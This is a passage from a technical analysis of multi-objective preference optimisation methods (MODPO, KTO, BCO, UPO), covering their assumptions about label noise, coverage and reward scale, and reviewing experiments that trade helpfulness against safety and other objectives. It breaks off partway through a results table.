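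### The noise model, coverage and scale

MODPO's guarantee holds only if there is enough data, the label noise follows the Bradley-Terry model, the comparisons cover the relevant responses, and the auxiliary rewards are on the same scale as the label reward.

The noise condition matters more for MODPO than for DPO. If A leads by 7 on helpfulness instead of 2, the weighted sum favours A by 0.5, and B should receive only about 0.1% of the labels. If labellers click the wrong button 1% of the time, B's share of the labels rises to 1.1%, the apparent helpfulness gap shrinks from 7 to 4.5, and MODPO's optimum moves from 0.5 to −0.75. With the same $\beta$ and reference model, A's share falls from 73% to 18%. DPO would still favour A despite the same shrinkage, because it needs only the majority to be right. MODPO also needs the size of the majority to be right, because it subtracts a margin.

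Labellers may also disagree for reasons unrelated to how close two responses are. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues treat the randomness in a preference as coming from which person is asked. Some people, when asked which response is more helpful, will choose the refusal because they disapprove of the answer. If this raises B's share to 40%, the optimum falls to −2.8. Safety is then counted twice, in the margin and in the helpfulness labels, which were supposed to exclude it.

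Coverage matters because comparing only A and B doesn't determine how often the model produces C, the safe explanation. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the loss they propose in place of DPO's also leaves this undetermined. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that in practice the data almost always contain too few comparisons, so controlling the ratio between two compared responses doesn't keep the model near the reference model.

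The network's architecture determines how training affects responses that nobody compared, and the effect can be harmful. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs a case in which DPO, limited to a restricted set of models, wrongly extrapolates high rewards to responses outside the dataset. The preferred responses in the data then become less likely than they were under the reference model.

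Even full coverage doesn't help if the network can't represent the ideal model. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO then finds the closest reward the network can represent, measured by a distance that depends on how often each pair appears in the data. In their example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has a single adjustable parameter, which makes the first response more likely whenever it makes the second less likely. If most of the comparisons are between the first and the third, DPO raises the probability of the first and so lowers that of the second, which is the best response. The average reward falls below its starting value, even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. RLHF can't reduce the average reward in this way, because it can always stay at the reference model.

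The same thing can happen to MODPO with A, B and C. Suppose the reference model produces all three equally often, and the network can only shift probability between refusing (B) and explaining (A and C together). If nearly all the comparisons are between A and B, MODPO correctly learns a gap of −2 between them, but lowers C's probability along with A's. The model then refuses about 96% of the time. Yet the weighted sums are 1, 3 and 5, so A and C average 3, the same as B, and RLHF on the weighted sum would leave the model unchanged. A language model with billions of parameters is far more flexible, and the example can't show how large the effect is in practice. But it shows that balanced labels and a perfect safety score aren't enough to make MODPO equivalent to RLHF.

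The last condition concerns scale. Helpfulness labels have a natural unit, since each extra point of reward gap multiplies the odds of winning by $e$, about 2.7, but a safety score can have any unit. If a developer's score is $c$ times the Bradley-Terry reward, the optimum becomes $c\,m + w_k d$, which for the A/B pair is $1 - 3c$ and changes sign at $c = 1/3$. If the score gap is half the true gap, the optimum is −0.5. If the score runs from 0 to 1 and the gap is 0.6, the optimum is +0.7, and the model answers the dangerous request about 80% of the time.

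A uniform error of scale does limited damage because it has the same effect as changing the weight on safety. The developer gets a different compromise from the one the nominal weights should produce, and a somewhat different effective KL penalty. Trying several weights will usually recover the intended balance. A developer who has some safety comparisons can also estimate $c$ beforehand by checking whether pairs with a score gap of 2 have an 88% majority, and rescale the scores if they don't.

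An uneven scale is harder to correct. Suppose the true safety gaps on two pairs are 6 and 2, but the measured gaps are 3 and 2 because the score flattens near the top. Doubling the safety weight corrects the first pair but makes the margin on the second twice as large as it should be, so no single weight is right for both. Scores confined to a fixed range, such as a toxicity classifier's probability, are prone to this problem, and they compress the gaps most where one response is extremely unsafe.

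A calibrated scale also doesn't determine how much safety should count. A Bradley-Terry gap measures how consistently people choose one response over the other. If nearly everyone preferred the version of an answer with one fewer typo, that gap would be as large as the safety gap between A and B, even though the typo hardly matters. The weights have to express that difference in importance, but a single weight per objective can't do so when trivial and serious differences in the same objective produce equally consistent choices.

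## Why these methods need paired responses

MODPO can work without human preferences, as the coin-toss version shows, but it still needs two responses to the same prompt. This requirement excludes much of the feedback developers collect, and Badrinath and colleagues treat it as a second weakness, separate from the problem with the gradient.

### What the pair cancels

The requirement comes from $Z(x)$, the rescaling constant in the exact solution. Write $\rho(x,y)$ for the log-ratio of a model's probability to the reference model's. For the ideal model and a single response,

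$$\beta\,\rho(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x).$$

A response's own reward therefore doesn't determine whether the ideal model makes it more or less likely than the reference model does. In the A/B example, answering (A) has a weighted sum of 1 and refusing (B) has 3. If these are the only two responses, the reference model produces them equally often and $\beta = 0.5$, then $\beta \log Z = 2.66$. The right-hand side is −1.66 for A and 0.34 for B, so A becomes less likely despite its positive reward. If B's weighted sum were −1 and A's were still 1, $\beta \log Z$ would be 0.66 and A would become more likely.

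Subtracting the equations for A and B removes $Z(x)$, as in DPO, because both responses answer the same prompt. With two different prompts, the subtraction leaves $\beta[\log Z(x_1) - \log Z(x_2)]$, which nobody can compute. DPO and MODPO therefore can't use a good answer to one prompt and a bad answer to another as a training pair.

The auxiliary reward, by contrast, can come from marks on single answers, as in Zhou and colleagues' question-answering experiments, or from a rule or a toxicity classifier, as long as it can score both responses in a pair.

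If a developer has a reward function for every objective, pairing responses is mostly just extra work, because the pairs can be labelled at random. Pairing is harder when the only feedback is human verdicts on single responses, because nobody has judged the second response. A classifier fitted to the verdicts could supply the missing judgement, but its errors would directly affect the margin.

### Where pairs fit badly

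Chatbot users usually see one response and can give it a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *KTO* that such binary feedback is more abundant than preferences, and cheaper and faster to collect. Personal writing histories also have one text per prompt.

Another problem is that most pairs carry no safety information when violations are rare. Suppose that 4% of responses are unsafe, independently of each other. Out of 10,000 pairs, about 9,216 then contain two safe responses, 768 contain one of each and 16 contain two unsafe ones. A safety score that only separates safe from unsafe gives a margin of zero in the first and last groups. MODPO therefore treats two unsafe responses the same as two safe ones, and raises the probability of whichever response the labellers preferred relative to the other. Only the 768 mixed pairs carry safety information, and in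 some of them the labellers preferred the unsafe response.

A preference label records which response is better but not whether either is good. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) imagine a model whose answers usually rate 9 out of 10, trained on pairs in which the winner rates 8 and the loser 6. Making the winner more likely could make this model worse. This is a practical risk because models weaker than Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote about 80% of the winning responses in UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset. Their method, anchored preference optimisation (APO), still uses pairs but also specifies whether each response should become more or less likely. One variant makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely. Another, for models that are already better than both responses, makes the winner less likely while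 still widening its lead over the loser. The developer has to know whether the model is better than the responses in the data, and neither variant lets a safety score reverse the label.

A designer's own goals may not appear in comparisons at all. Badrinath and colleagues wanted responses that older primary and middle school pupils could read. They computed a reading grade $g$ with a standard formula and scored each response by

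$$\min\!\Big(\max\!\Big(\frac{9-g}{5},\,0\Big),\,1\Big),$$

which is 1 at fourth grade or below and 0 at ninth grade or above. Paying people to compare reading grades would be wasteful when a program can calculate them. But this counts against plain DPO, which has no place for the score, more than against MODPO. A sixth-grade response scores 0.6 and an eighth-grade one 0.2, so MODPO can put the weighted difference of 0.4 into the margin. The remaining difficulty is that the label on the pair concerns something else and still fixes the direction of the update.

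### What the ranking theorem shows

Badrinath and colleagues also give a general argument against comparisons. They prove that learning the exact ranking of a prompt's $N$ possible responses takes on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons, whereas a reward function needs only one score per response.

The proof treats the task as sorting. There are $N!$ possible orders, and in the worst case a comparison eliminates no more than half of those that remain, so sorting takes at least $\log_2 N!$ comparisons. Ten responses need at least 22 comparisons or 10 scores, and a thousand need at least 8,530 comparisons or 1,000 scores. (Badrinath and colleagues write the bound with $O$, the notation for an upper limit, but the sorting argument gives a lower limit of the same order.)

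The number of comparisons a sorting algorithm needs is correct if the comparisons are error-free, but it is too low for a fixed dataset because a sorting algorithm chooses each comparison based on earlier results. If the pairs are fixed in advance and one is left out, those two responses might be neighbours in the ranking, and no other comparison could then order them. Guaranteeing a full ranking would require every pair, which means 45 comparisons for ten responses and 499,500 for a thousand.

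The contrast with rewards is less convincing, because it assumes that somebody already has the scores. Badrinath and colleagues give one divided by the rank as an example of a suitable reward, but calculating it requires the ranking. Scores don't reduce the amount of information needed, either. Giving each of a thousand responses its own place requires a score with a thousand levels, which takes about 10 bits per response, or 10,000 bits in total. The 8,530 comparisons supply at most one bit each, so they contain no more information than the scores. Scores save labour only if a person or a program can make such a fine judgement in one step. A reading-level formula can do this, but a person who rates helpfulness from 1 to 5 can distinguish only five levels.

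The theorem also matters little for MODPO's auxiliary objectives, which already enter as scores. With random labels in both orders, MODPO fits the reward gap on each pair. For $N$ responses, $N - 1$ pairs are enough, because if the first response is paired with the second, the second with the third and so on, every other gap is a sum of these gaps.

An exact ranking wouldn't be enough to determine the ideal model, which depends on the sizes of the reward gaps. Many rewards share the same ranking but have very different ideal models. Error-free comparisons would also be one-sided, which is the case where MODPO fails. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. No dataset could include scores or comparisons for all of them, so both approaches depend on how the network generalises, which the theorem doesn't cover.

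### KTO: a reference point instead of a second response

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on single responses that carry a verdict of desirable or undesirable. Its name comes from prospect theory, in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues observe that DPO's reference point is the rejected response. KTO replaces it with an average over everything the model might say:

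$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(\rho - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable},\\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \rho)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}.\end{cases}$$

Here $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model on that prompt, $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight the two kinds of example, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever weight applies to the example.

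The divergence $z_0$ is the average of $\rho$ over the model's own responses. For the ideal model, $Z(x)$ contributes the same term to $\rho$ and $z_0$, so it cancels, and $\beta(\rho - z_0)$ equals the reward of this response minus the average reward of the model's responses to the same prompt. KTO therefore still makes a comparison within the prompt, but needs no second response in the data.

Sampling enough responses to calculate $z_0$ would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from a small batch. They match each prompt with the response to the next prompt, average the log-ratios, and set the average to zero if it is negative. They don't use each prompt's own response because people have often picked it for being clearly good or bad. The whole batch shares one estimate, so the cancellation is no longer exact for each prompt. They also treat $z_0$ as a constant when they compute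 the gradient.

For an undesirable response, the gradient of one example is

$$+\lambda_U\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad u = \beta(\rho - z_0),$$

and for a desirable one it has a minus sign and $\lambda_D$. Gradient descent therefore lowers an undesirable response directly, without a better one to set against it. The product $\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$ peaks at 0.25 when $u = 0$ and falls to 0.007 when $u$ is 5 or −5. Ethayarajh and colleagues see an advantage in this, since an example that the model finds very hard to fit may have the wrong label. The disadvantage is that KTO almost ignores a thumbs-down on a response that the model has already come to favour strongly.

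When violations are rare, $\lambda_U$, the weight on each undesirable example, needs to be larger. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the desirable examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. With 96 safe responses for every 4 unsafe ones, each unsafe response would count 16 to 24 times as much as a safe one. They suggest weighting unsafe responses even more heavily may work better for preventing toxicity.

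Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether KTO works without pairs by keeping only one response per prompt from OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations, which removed 72% of the training data. GPT-4 preferred the resulting Mistral 7B model's responses to the dataset's own in 63.1% of comparisons, against 60.0% for DPO trained on the full pairs. This is good evidence that KTO doesn't need pairs, but the 90% intervals extend nearly four points either side, so it is weak evidence that KTO beats DPO. In another test, with Llama 7B, KTO still outperformed DPO after they discarded up to 90% of the desirable responses. For both tests, they labelled every winner in the preference data as desirable and every loser as undesirable, which they call a naive assumption.

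### What KTO does with disagreement

KTO handles conflicting labels differently from DPO. If a share $p$ of the verdicts on a response are positive, KTO's average update to that response is proportional to $p\lambda_D - (1-p)\lambda_U$. With equal weights, KTO raises the response's probability whenever $p$ exceeds one half, and the updates shrink but never change sign. DPO stops increasing the margin $h$ when $\sigma(h) = p$.

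Suppose 60% of labellers prefer A, the reference model produces B four times as often as A, and $\beta = 0.5$. DPO multiplies the odds of A over B by $1.5^2 = 2.25$, which leaves B ahead by 1.8 to 1. KTO keeps raising A relative to B. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage of KTO because the majority's preference wins, although they acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness. But under the KL-penalised objective, the correct multiple is 2.25, and KTO overshoots it.

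This example contradicts Badrinath and colleagues' claim to have proved that KTO has the same ideal model as DPO and RLHF. Their proof applies a log-odds function to each term inside an average, and that changes which model maximises the average.

Removing the pairs also doesn't settle a conflict between objectives, because someone still has to decide how much each objective counts. Answer A deserves a thumbs-up for helpfulness and a thumbs-down for safety. If the data contain both labels and the two weights are equal, their effects on training cancel exactly, however dangerous the answer is.

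### Later work on binary feedback

Binary classifier optimisation (BCO), published in 2025, keeps KTO's single verdicts but changes the reference point and the shape of the loss. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, write the loss as $-\log\sigma(\beta\rho - \delta)$ for a thumbs-up and $-\log\sigma(\delta - \beta\rho)$ for a thumbs-down. The reference point $\delta$ is halfway between the average implicit rewards of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down groups. The logarithm makes the weight of a wrongly placed example rise towards 1, as in DPO, whereas in KTO it fades. The evidence on which shape is better is limited. When Ethayarajh and colleagues put a logarithm into KTO, accuracy fell by 11.0 points on mathematics problems and by 9.4 on a mixed reasoning benchmark, but they kept KTO's reference point.

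To adapt a model to one person's writing, Ma and colleagues treat that person's past texts as positive examples and other people's texts as negative ones. But much of what other people write is acceptable to the target user, so a plain binary loss would teach the model to avoid the features of competent writing along with other people's quirks.

Their correction comes from positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier on known positives and a mixed, unlabelled group. Let $L^+$ and $L^-$ be the average losses when texts count as positive and negative, and let $s$ be the estimated overlap between the two groups. The loss is

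$$L^{+}_{\mathrm{own}} + \frac{1}{1-s}\max\big\{0,\; L^{-}_{\mathrm{others}} - s\,L^{-}_{\mathrm{own}}\big\}.$$

The subtracted term pushes the user's own texts up, which offsets the penalty on features they share with other users' texts. Ma and colleagues report consistent gains over their baselines on five writing tasks, scored by word overlap with the user's real text. These tasks have only one objective, so the gains don't show how binary losses handle a conflict like the one between A and B. The method also depends on the estimate of $s$, because the model still unlearns shared skills if $s$ is too low.

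### UPO: a separate term for the auxiliary rewards

Badrinath and colleagues' own method, Unified Preference Optimization (UPO), leaves the preference loss alone and adds a second term for the auxiliary rewards:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}} - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\omega(x,y)\, \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \omega = \exp\!\Big(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\big[R(x,y) - V(x)\big]\Big).$$

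$R$ is the combined auxiliary reward, and $V(x)$ is a small network's prediction of that reward from the prompt alone. Their difference, the advantage, measures how much better a response is than expected for its prompt. The constant $\alpha$ sets how sharply the weight $\omega$ changes with the advantage, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the whole term. Badrinath and colleagues normally use KTO as the preference loss, so that no part of the method needs paired responses. DPO also works, but it requires pairs.

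The second term comes from $\tilde\pi$, the ideal model for the auxiliary rewards alone, which also appeared in the second reading of MODPO. UPO trains the model to make $\tilde\pi$'s typical responses likely. Sampling from $\tilde\pi$ takes too much compute, so Badrinath and colleagues reweight the responses in the dataset, treating them as if the reference model had produced them. They then drop $Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt. This changes how much each prompt counts but not the relative weights of responses to the same prompt.

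The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UPO}} = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}} - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\omega(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Unlike in MODPO, each response has its own weight and the second term contains no label, so B can receive a large upward push even if every labeller rejected it.

The A/B pair shows the effect. Use DPO as the preference loss, let every label name A, and put both responses in the second term. If $V$ lies midway between their safety scores, the weighted advantages $\alpha(R - V)$ are −1.5 for A and 1.5 for B. With $\beta = 0.5$, the weights are 0.05 and 20. MODPO would move towards answering without limit, but UPO settles at a finite balance:

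| $\gamma$ | A's share of the joint probability |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 8% |
| 2 | 2.4% |

UPO also depends much less on contrary labels. At $\gamma = 0.5$, A's share is 7% when the labels follow the Bradley-Terry proportions and 8% when they are unanimous. Both shares exceed the weighted-sum target of 2%. With unanimous labels, a $\gamma$ of about 2.8 would give 2%, but the method provides no way to identify that value.

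Badrinath and colleagues prove that a version of UPO reaches the ideal model, but they train a different version. The proof uses the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the trained model's responses, and replaces the preference loss with the expected preference reward. In training they use the forward divergence, which averages over $\tilde\pi$'s responses, because the reverse one would require sampling or importance weights.

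### Whether UPO can push a response down

Badrinath and colleagues write that UPO's rejected responses "can be upweighted or downweighted arbitrarily and independently" of the chosen ones. They can be weighted independently, but downweighting a bad response only makes its probability rise less. An exponential is always positive, so UPO's second term raises the probability of every response in the data. KTO's gradient, by contrast, lowers the probability of undesirable responses.

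A bad response can still become less likely, because probabilities sum to 1, but only if the data contains a better response to the same prompt or a similar one. In the example, A loses probability because B's weight is 400 times as large. If the dataset contained only A, the second term would raise A's probability.

The advantage can make this worse. Suppose the only recorded response to a prompt is unsafe, and the value network learns to predict a low score for that prompt. The advantage is then close to zero and the weight close to 1, so UPO trains the model to imitate the unsafe response as strongly as an average response to a harmless prompt. A value network that generalises from safer responses to similar prompts would predict a higher score and reduce the weight. UPO does not need explicit pairs, but it still needs some comparison to distinguish a bad response from a difficult prompt.

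The weights also vary less when unsafe responses are rare. Badrinath and colleagues gave safety a weight of 0.95 within $R$ and reading level 0.05. If $\alpha/\beta$ were 5, the most unsafe response would get less than a hundredth of the weight of a safe one, but the gap between the best and worst reading levels would change the weight by a factor of only 1.28. Since more than 95% of their responses were safe, most weights would be close to 1, and the second term would be close to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on nearly the whole dataset, including rejected responses. Any measured advantage of UPO over MODPO could therefore come partly from this extra fine-tuning rather than from using auxiliary rewards without pairs.

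## What experiments show about MODPO under conflict

The gradient argument and the expected-loss calculation lead to different predictions when most labels go against the auxiliary objective. If a negative margin can only weaken a label, MODPO should end up close to the reference model where conflicts are severe and close to DPO where they are mild. But if contrary labels are common enough, the margin should be able to move the model against the majority of its labels. The experiments below scored only the trained models' answers and did not track $h$ on the conflicting pairs during training, so their evidence is indirect.

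### The original tests

Zhou and colleagues trained on 8,000 of their 10,000 BeaverTails pairs. In the synthetic version of the safety test, they labelled the pairs using two reward models published with the dataset, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They later used the same reward models to score the trained models, so the scores reflected the same criteria as the labels.

With $\beta = 0.1$, MODPO's front was at least as good as that of multi-objective RLHF at a similar KL divergence. With $\beta = 0.5$, MODPO was further ahead but also moved slightly further from the reference model. At both settings it beat two simpler methods, the weighted sum of DPO losses and DPO soups, which trains one DPO model per objective and averages their parameters.

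MODPO generally did better on helpfulness, and RLHF did slightly better on harmlessness. We would expect this from the gradient argument, because the labels concerned helpfulness and safety entered only through the margin. Zhou and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that refusing is an easy way to be harmless, so a model can learn it through reinforcement learning without much exploration. The ablation described earlier gives their explanation some support, because swapping the roles of the two objectives left the front about the same. If the fixed direction had caused the shortfall in harmlessness, training on safety labels should have removed it, although a difference this small would be easy to miss.

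The reward models' labels probably always favoured the higher-scoring response, since the paper mentions no random draw. If so, MODPO's guarantee did not hold for individual pairs. Its fronts still matched RLHF's, probably because the prompts are all similar attempts to provoke harm. The data should therefore contain many comparisons between a more and a less compliant answer, and the more compliant answer won't always have the higher helpfulness score.

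Another version of the experiment used the dataset's human labels. GPT-4 judged harmlessness, and GPT-3.5 judged which answer to a harmful request was more helpful, because GPT-4's content policy prevented it from doing so. MODPO again produced the better Pareto front.

The question-answering experiments are a weaker test of conflict because their objectives competed very little. Zhou and colleagues combined overall preference with one specific objective (relevance, factual accuracy or completeness), and putting more weight on the specific objective hardly lowered the preference score. MODPO beat RLHF in these experiments. Training one model took 9.4 GPU hours with MODPO and 34.0 with RLHF, about the same ratio as in the safety test.

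The same reward models guided training and scored the answers. By their scores, best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, clearly beat both methods. Zhou and colleagues call this comparison unfair because best-of-$n$ selects its answers using the same reward models that evaluate them. The result still shows that the model could generate answers that scored much higher on these rewards.

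### Safety scores across the weights

Tsoi and Dönmez repeated the safety set-up in September 2026 with a closely related dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF-10K. They trained Alpaca 7B on 9,000 pairs and scored its answers with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harm, which they call cost. When the helpfulness weight is zero, the model is the DPO model trained on safety labels.

| Helpfulness weight | Reward (higher is more helpful) | Cost (lower is safer) |
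|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.24 | −2.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 2.10 |
| 0.4 | 2.42 | 5.82 |
| 0.6 | 4.47 | 9.86 |
| 0.8 | 5.80 | 11.76 |
| 1 | 8.48 | 13.20 |

All the models with a positive weight trained on the same helpfulness labels, so the weighting and the margin must explain why cost is 2.10 at a weight of 0.2 and 13.20 at a weight of 1. These results do not include the untrained Alpaca model's score, so we can't tell whether the low-weight models moved towards safety or just moved less towards compliance.

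Tsoi and Dönmez also trained models at weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The models at 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9 were each worse on both scores than a model at a neighbouring weight, so with one run per weight, chance variation seems to be about as large as the effect of changing the weight by 0.1. The largest change in cost between neighbouring weights, 4.90, was between 0 and 0.1, where training switches from DPO on safety labels to MODPO on helpfulness labels. The gradient argument gives reason to expect trouble there, because conflicting labels have almost no gradient at such a low weight. However, cost also changed by 3.44 between 0.2 and 0.3, so chance could account for much of the change between 0 and 0.1.

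A developer who wants a weight between those of two trained models can also average their LoRA adjustments. The averaged model differed from a model trained at the target weight by an average of 1.11 in reward and 1.18 in cost. Using the nearest trained model instead gave differences of 1.06 and 2.32. Some differences were gains. At a target weight of 0.7, averaging gave a reward of 5.09 and a cost of 10.86, compared with 3.54 and 10.58 for direct training.

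### UPO's comparison

The strongest experimental evidence against MODPO comes from Badrinath and colleagues, who used it to train three Pythia models (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and two Llama models (7 and 13 billion). They trained each model for one pass over the dialogue data described earlier, with the same auxiliary reward, weighted 0.95 for safety and 0.05 for reading level.

The safety test used the most unsafe prompts in the evaluation set. The toxicity classifier that supplied the safety reward scored each answer on categories such as toxicity, insults and threats. An answer counted as a violation in a category if it scored worse than the dataset's preferred response by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A polite answer can therefore count as a violation if the preferred response was slightly more polite. GPT-4 Turbo also compared the model's answers with the preferred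 responses for helpfulness, safety and conciseness.

| Method | Violations, 10% most unsafe prompts | Violations, 20% most unsafe | Violations, all prompts | Reading-level score | Preferred by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 36.2% | 35.6% | 2.7% | 0.49 | 29.4% |
| DPO | 50.2% | 46.8% | 3.5% | 0.31 | 22.4% |
| MODPO | 46.8% | 47.9% | 4.0% | 0.32 | 22.1% |
| UPO | 28.2% | 29.6% | 2.2% | 0.51 | 32.3% |

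MODPO had fewer violations than DPO on the most unsafe tenth of the prompts, but more on the most unsafe fifth and on the full set. Most of its lead on the most unsafe tenth came from the smallest model, where MODPO's violation rate was 52.1% and DPO's was 62.4%. Across the other four models, MODPO averaged 45.5% and DPO 47.2%. So adding safety and reading level to the loss made almost no difference to either.

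The published intervals understate the uncertainty. For one model on the most unsafe tenth, the interval is about ±5 points, which would require nearly 400 independent judgements. That tenth contains only about 51 of the 512 evaluation prompts, so the calculation apparently treats every category of every answer as independent, even though an insulting answer is often toxic too. With only 51 independent observations, the interval would be about ±14 points. UPO's lead over MODPO is still convincing because it appears in all five models, but the small differences between MODPO and DPO are not.

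UPO's advantage over MODPO also has more than one source. The supervised model, which had no preference training, had 10.6 points fewer violations than MODPO, and UPO had 8.0 points fewer than the supervised model. UPO's second term resembles supervised fine-tuning, so it could have produced much of the 10.6-point reduction without a useful safety reward. The pattern is clearer for reading level, where UPO leads MODPO by 0.19 but the supervised model by only 0.02.

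Badrinath and colleagues ran part of the experiment needed to separate the two effects. They replaced the auxiliary reward with random numbers and retrained the 13-billion-parameter Llama model. They calculate that the second term then amounts to noisy supervised fine-tuning with an average weight of about 1.2. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers 47.4% of the time, compared with 44.8% for the model trained with the real reward and 38.8% for MODPO. The content of the reward therefore doesn't explain UPO's lead in GPT-4's judgements. Badrinath and colleagues did not report safety or reading level for the random-reward model, so we don't know how much the reward contributed to UPO's safety.

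GPT-4's preferences also depended heavily on its instructions. The main prompt told it not to favour unnecessarily long answers, and on the same Llama model UPO had a higher win rate than DPO, 44.4% to 36.1%. With the prompt from AlpacaEval, a standard chatbot benchmark, DPO led by 58.1% to 38.8%. DPO's answers averaged more than three times the length of the preferred responses, and length and win rate had a correlation of 0.90 across the methods tested with that prompt.

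### Vanishing gradients or small margins?

A vanishing gradient doesn't seem to explain these results. If training had stalled on the conflicting pairs, MODPO should have kept more of the supervised model's behaviour. Reading level is the clearest case, because the preferred response was harder to read in 54.1% of pairs. MODPO still followed the labels almost as far as DPO did, with its reading-level score falling from 0.49 to 0.32.

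A weak auxiliary reward explains this better. The appendix mentions "some hyperparameter tuning" for MODPO but doesn't give the helpfulness weight or any scaling factor for the reward, so the margins are unknown. At equal weights, as calculated earlier, a reward between 0 and 1 cannot lower the starting gradient weight below 0.27. Two equally safe responses at opposite ends of the reading scale would differ in reward by only 0.05. If the one that is harder to read is preferred, the starting weight would be 0.49, close to DPO's 0.5.

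The labels have much more influence than reading level. A helpfulness gap of 2, as in the A/B example, is forty times the largest reward difference that reading level could produce, so MODPO's ideal model would differ little from DPO's even if the labels met every condition of the guarantee.

A low helpfulness weight would increase the margin's influence, but vanishing gradients would still be rare. At a helpfulness weight of 0.1, the pair with opposite reading levels would start with a gradient weight of 0.39. The helpfulness weight would have to drop to about 0.01 before that pair's gradient weight fell below 0.01. The gradient would nearly vanish at a much higher helpfulness weight for a pair with an unsafe preferred response and a safe rejected one. Its gradient weight would start at about 0.02 when the helpfulness weight is 0.2. But the classifier flagged fewer than 5% of responses as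 unsafe, so such pairs can't explain why MODPO behaved like DPO across the whole dataset.

Badrinath and colleagues blame the scarcity of unsafe examples and the frequency of conflicting labels. They add that Zhou and colleagues benefited from reward models trained on expert annotations from the dataset in question. A reward's scale may matter as much as its quality, since the relevance reward in the question-answering experiments can produce margins many times larger than a score between 0 and 1 can.

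Results from other methods in the comparison suggest that the label's fixed direction isn't the only obstacle. Three offline reinforcement-learning methods, which learn from stored responses and give each response its own reward, had violation rates of 37.1%, 39.2% and 67.7% on the most unsafe tenth of prompts, and none did better than the supervised model. A DPO variant with no margin, which included the auxiliary reward in the prompt, had a rate of 51.5% on the 13-billion-parameter Llama model, close to DPO's 50.2% and MODPO's 46.8%. But UPO reached 27.0% on that model with DPO as its preference loss, so its success didn't depend on KTO.

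Multiplying the auxiliary reward by ten, or lowering the helpfulness weight to match, would enlarge the margins and could decide between the two explanations. If the original margins were too small, violations should fall below the supervised model's 36.2%. If the fixed direction was the obstacle, they should fall towards that figure but not below it. Badrinath and colleagues report that UPO beat MODPO at every setting they tried on the largest Llama model, but they don't list the settings. Their Pareto fronts compare UPO with offline reinforcement learning and leave out MODPO.

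### Conflict rates and joint improvement

Tsoi and Dönmez varied the amount of conflict by pairing helpfulness with different second objectives. They took their labels from HelpSteer, in which people scored answers to about 10,000 prompts for several qualities, and UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored answers to about 64,000 prompts. They always used helpfulness for the preference labels and a reward model trained on the second objective for the margin. They trained Llama 2 7B on HelpSteer and Alpaca 7B on UltraFeedback, with helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.8 or 0.9.

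Before training with MODPO, they measured the conflict rate and what they call the reference-model score correlation. To compute the correlation, they generated one answer to each of 400 prompts with the reference model and scored every answer on both objectives using ArmoRM, a reward model that gives separate scores for different qualities. A correlation near 1 means that the reference model's more helpful answers also score higher on the second objective. They also used ArmoRM to score the trained models on the same prompts.

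| Second objective | Dataset | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weights at which both objectives improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | HelpSteer | 2.7% | 0.98 | All |
| Coherence | HelpSteer | 6.7% | 0.91 | All |
| Complexity | HelpSteer | 20.2% | 0.10 | Two of five |
| Longer answers | HelpSteer | 22.6% | −0.16 | Only 0.9 |
| Shorter answers | HelpSteer | 77.4% | 0.16 | None |
| Instruction-following | UltraFeedback | 16.4% | 0.88 | None |
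| Honesty | UltraFeedback | 18.1% | 0.85 | None |
| Truthfulness | UltraFeedback | 19.2% | 0.81 | None |

On HelpSteer, the conflict rate predicted the outcome well. When the two objectives nearly always agreed, MODPO improved both, with the largest gains when helpfulness had little weight. With correctness as the second objective and a helpfulness weight of 0.1, the helpfulness score rose from 0.621 to 0.702 and correctness from 0.636 to 0.706. A more correct answer is usually more helpful, so the margin provided much of the same information as the helpfulness labels.

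The same measurements failed to predict the results on UltraFeedback. Its conflict rates were slightly lower than the rate for complexity and its correlations were high, yet every model scored lower than the reference model on the second objective.

### Shorter answers from labels that favour longer ones

The objective of writing shorter answers gives the closest published test of the claim that MODPO degenerates under conflict. In 77.4% of the pairs labelled for both qualities, the more helpful answer was the longer one. A low helpfulness weight also made the auxiliary objective dominant. These are the two conditions under which Badrinath and colleagues expect MODPO to fail. This is how the HelpSteer models scored:

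| Helpfulness weight | Mean length in words | Verbosity score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 202 | 0.420 | 0.621 |
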